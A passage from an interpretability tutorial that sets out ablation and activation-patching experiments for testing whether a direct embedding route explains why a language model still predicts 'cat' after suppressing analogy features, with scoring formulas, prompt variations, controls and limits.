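"Cat" stays ahead of "dog" when either the backbone or the direct route is removed, but falls behind when both are. Each can therefore keep "cat" ahead without the other. A researcher who removed only one of them, whichever it was, would mistakenly conclude that it was unnecessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes this as an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce the output, so corrupting just one has no effect.

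Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for how much two removals affect each other:

cross-interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B

Here, removing both the direct route and the backbone reduces performance by 3.5, removing only the backbone reduces it by 0.8, and removing only the direct route reduces it by 1.1. The cross-interaction is therefore 3.5 − 0.8 − 1.1 = 1.6. A positive value means that removing either part reduces performance more when the other is already gone. For example, removing the direct route after the backbone reduces performance by 2.7 instead of 1.1.

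The swap is the same in both conditions, so the extra 1.6 must come from the direct route contributing more when the backbone is off. That can happen only if the attention patterns or the normalisation have changed, for example because later heads attend more to "kitten". If all four features are in layer 25, no attention comes after them, so a large cross-interaction would be hard to explain.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured similar changes in GPT-2 small. Removing one backup head lowered the right name's lead by 0.05 when the three main heads were intact and by 0.31 when they were gone. Heads that work in series, where one supplies information that the other uses, showed the opposite pattern. In all 36 such pairs, removing either head lowered the lead less if the other was already gone. But the sign of the change alone does not identify the relationship, because they also found positive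 values between heads that help the right name and heads that work against it.

Now suppose that removing both leaves "cat" with a lead of 1.6 instead of −0.5. If the two effects were additive, the lead would be only 3.0 − 0.8 − 1.1 = 1.1. The larger lead points to a missed route, which could run through features outside the backbone, an error node or the layer-0 MLP. The next experiment is to add these candidates to the removed set one group at a time until the lead disappears.

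The right baseline for this comparison is the cat-minus-dog difference on the lamb prompt in step 2, which was −1.5. Zero is the wrong baseline because the model may give one pet a higher logit even without "kitten" in the prompt. The original difference was 4.5 above the baseline. A difference of 1.6 is still 3.1 above it, while −0.5 is only 1.0 above it.

Removing more of a model can do less damage, so a lead that survives a removal is harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, removing the 26 heads known to perform the name task lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the other 118 heads raised the right name's lead when the 26 were present and lowered it when they were absent. If "cat" recovers after a second removal on the puppy prompt, the researcher should check whether that removal also weakened "dog".

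### Step 4: Keep only the direct route

Steps 2 and 3 test what happens when the direct route is missing. To test whether the route is sufficient, the experiment can be reversed by running the lamb prompt with "kitten" put back on the direct route. *A Implies B* (2024) used the same kind of test on a set of attention heads for logical reasoning. It ran a model on an altered prompt, held the other heads at their outputs from the original prompt, and let only the chosen heads respond to the change. Those heads were enough to bring the output close to what the altered prompt normally produced.

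The third row of the table in step 2 already contains the result for the invented example. With "kitten" only on the direct route, cat minus dog is 0.0. To turn such results into percentages, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores. Adapted to this experiment, they are:

faithfulness = (lead with only the route − baseline) / (normal lead − baseline)

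completeness = (lead without the route − baseline) / (normal lead − baseline)

The baseline is the lead on the lamb prompt, −1.5. Faithfulness is therefore 1.5 / 4.5, or 33%, and completeness is 3.4 / 4.5, or 76%. A low completeness score is good, because a route that fully explained the effect of "kitten" would score 100% on faithfulness and 0% on completeness. Here the direct route accounts for some of the effect, but most of it comes from elsewhere. Arora and colleagues replaced components with their averages instead of using a second prompt, and found that about 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

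The model's actual answer matters too. "Cat" could overtake "dog" in this test while "sheep", the right answer for "lamb", stays ahead of both.

The test is worth running with two sets of attention patterns. With the patterns from the lamb prompt, the embedding of "kitten" has to produce the answer without any help in directing attention. With the patterns from the kitten prompt, the features influence attention as they normally do. A route that is sufficient only with the kitten patterns needs the features to set its strength, even though no feature carries its content.

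Removing all the MLPs would be a stricter test, but it would probably prove little. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the name task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but could no longer do it when they removed all the MLPs after the first. A model damaged that badly might fail even if a direct route normally supplied the answer.

Even if the direct route passes the sufficiency test, features could still supply the same answer in parallel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, where any group with most of the votes can determine the outcome even though others also voted. The completeness score helps detect these parallel contributions.

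### Step 5: Vary the prompt

The next test is whether the direct route responds to the relation in the first pair. These prompts separate association from analogy to different degrees:

| Change | Prompt | Answer that fits the relation | Likely answer from association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first pair | Kitten is to | None | cat |
| Use an unrelated first pair | Hammer is to cloud as kitten is to | None | cat |
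| Change the relation | Puppy is to bark as kitten is to | meow | cat |
| Swap the pairs | Kitten is to cat as puppy is to | dog | dog |
| Use synonyms | Small is to tiny as big is to | large | large or small |
| Use antonyms | Hot is to cold as big is to | small | large or small |
| Use capitals | Paris is to France as Berlin is to | Germany | Germany |

For each prompt, we record the answer and repeat the measurements from steps 1 and 2. The weights that turn an embedding into a contribution to the logits are the same in every prompt, so if the contribution of "kitten" to the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit changes when the first pair changes, attention or normalisation must have caused the change. If the contribution stays the same even when the right answer is "meow", the route is a fixed association that does not depend on the analogy.

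The unrelated pair follows a design from *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026). One of its prompts paired opposites, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then asked for the opposite of "clean". The altered prompt replaced "hot" with "house" and "big" with "eagle" but kept the other words, which removed the relation without changing the final question. For the puppy prompt, "Hammer is to dog as kitten is to" would be even closer to the original, because it changes only one word and keeps "dog" as a competing answer.

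Synonym and antonym prompts are most useful when they share a cue word, such as "big", because a route that depends only on that word should favour the same answer in both prompts. If the direct contribution to the logit of "large" minus the logit of "small" changes sign between the two prompts, the attention heads respond to the relation. If only the features' contribution changes, the relation affects the answer through the MLPs.

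Swapping the pairs helps remove a general preference for "cat". For questions about which of two animals is bigger, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest asking half the questions with "smaller" so that the influence of common words cancels out on average. On the puppy prompt, the equivalent is to average cat minus dog in the original order with dog minus cat in the swapped order. A constant preference for "cat" raises the first measurement and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels in the average.

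The capital prompts test whether "kitten" is a special case. If the explanation Alagbe and colleagues suggest is right, the direct edge from "kitten" to "cat" should be stronger, relative to the total, than the edge from "Berlin" to "Germany". Birardi and Paulo's questions about state capitals would be a useful further comparison, because swapping features can redirect Gemma-2-2B's answers to them.

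A mechanism that explains a model's answer to one wording may not explain its answer to another. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, found 12 attention heads that produced the right verb form for a single named subject with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the full model. For plural subjects, an expanded set of 23 heads reached 53%, compared with 88% for the full model. Africa warns that the search could have missed heads that work only in combination, because it added heads one at a time. Searching for the heads on the kitten route one at a time would carry the same risk.

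### Step 6: Vary the strength and add controls

The previous steps replace features with realistic values, but Alagbe and colleagues pushed each one by −80. An experimenter can connect the two approaches by repeating the backbone suppression at several strengths, such as −20, −40, −80 and −160, and once with the features set exactly to zero, recording both the answer and the logits each time. If "cat" loses its lead at −160 but keeps it when four random features are suppressed just as strongly, the original push was probably too weak.

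Each run needs a matched control of four random features that are active on the prompt and come from the same layers as the backbone features. Birardi and Paulo drew three such sets for each feature swap and used the most influential features in the graph as a second control.

Their method for choosing the swap strength is also worth copying. When a swap failed at the standard strength, they tried a coarse range of other strengths. If that failed too, they found the interval where the model's output changed fastest and refined the strength six times within it. Trying many strengths makes a chance success more likely, so they ran the same search on the random sets.

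The direct-route test needs its own controls. One control swaps the embedding of a different word, such as "as", on that word's direct route. Another swaps "kitten" but blocks the change in every head except a random few, then compares those heads with the ones that contributed most in step 1.

Suppressing random groups of four backbone features, instead of all nine or ten, on each of the other six prompts could show whether "cat" needs a special explanation. If "Germany" and "Japan" survive about half the time, "cat" may survive only because its backbone is small.

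Finally, the tests should cover many prompts. There are few distinct words for young animals, so the set would also have to include other closely related pairs, such as "documentary" and "film". The results for individual prompts should accompany the average, because a direct route might explain some answers completely and others not at all.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares five explanations for the survival of "cat". In practice, more than one could be true.

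| Step | Direct route normally drives the answer | Direct route is a backup | Other features or error nodes drive it | Suppression was too weak | "Cat" fits the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct edge to cat minus dog | Large and positive | Small | Small, with large edges from other features or error nodes | Small, with large edges from the backbone | Contributions from several animal words |
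| 2. Swap "kitten" on the direct route | Large drop | Small drop | Little change | Little change | Small drop |
| 3. Cross the removals | Most of the lead goes with the direct route alone | Lead disappears only when both are off | Lead survives both | Complete removal of the backbone is enough | Lead survives until other animal words are removed |
| 4. Keep only the direct route | "Cat" wins | "Cat" wins only with attention patterns from the backbone-off run | "Cat" loses | "Cat" loses | "Cat" loses |
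| 5. Vary the prompt | Direct push towards "cat" on most kitten prompts | Little direct push while the backbone works | Depends on what the other features respond to | Answer follows the relation | "Cat" is likely in most texts about pets |
| 6. Vary the strength and add controls | "Cat" survives until random features do similar damage | Direct contribution grows as the backbone weakens | Adding the missed features breaks the answer | "Cat" fails at higher strengths before random features do damage | "Cat" survives moderate damage of any kind |

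A missed route and weak suppression both predict a small direct edge, so steps 3 and 6 are the most useful for telling them apart. The topic explanation is the hardest to rule out because it could involve direct routes not only from "kitten" but also from "puppy" and "dog". Repeating step 2 for those two words would measure how much their routes contribute.

### Limits of the procedure

Because step 2 freezes attention, it can attribute effects of the analogy features to the direct route. A partial remedy is to repeat step 2 on the kitten prompt with attention patterns from "Hammer is to cloud as kitten is to", which has the same layout but no usable relation. If the direct effect shrinks, the route depends on the analogy. Identifying the features responsible would still require tracing the attention scores.

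The interventions can also create combinations of activations that no ordinary prompt produces. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a possible case in a transformer that classifies particle jets. For several heads in the model's main circuit, transplanting just that head's output from a successful run made performance worse. The paper attributes this to an inconsistency between the transplanted output and the rest of the run. The problem should be small in step 2, where the MLPs never respond to the mixture of "lamb" and "kitten". It is more serious in step 3, where every layer after the suppressed features processes an altered stream.

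When effects are non-additive, a route may not have a single importance. For one of the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 2.575 when they restored its output in a corrupted run, but only 0.294 when they corrupted its output in a normal run. The head ranked first of 144 by the first measurement and twelfth by the second. The gap tends to be smaller when the two prompts are more alike, which is another reason to replace "kitten" with "lamb" rather than "Berlin". Even so, any result for the direct route should include both the loss from removing it in the kitten prompt and the gain from adding it to the lamb prompt.
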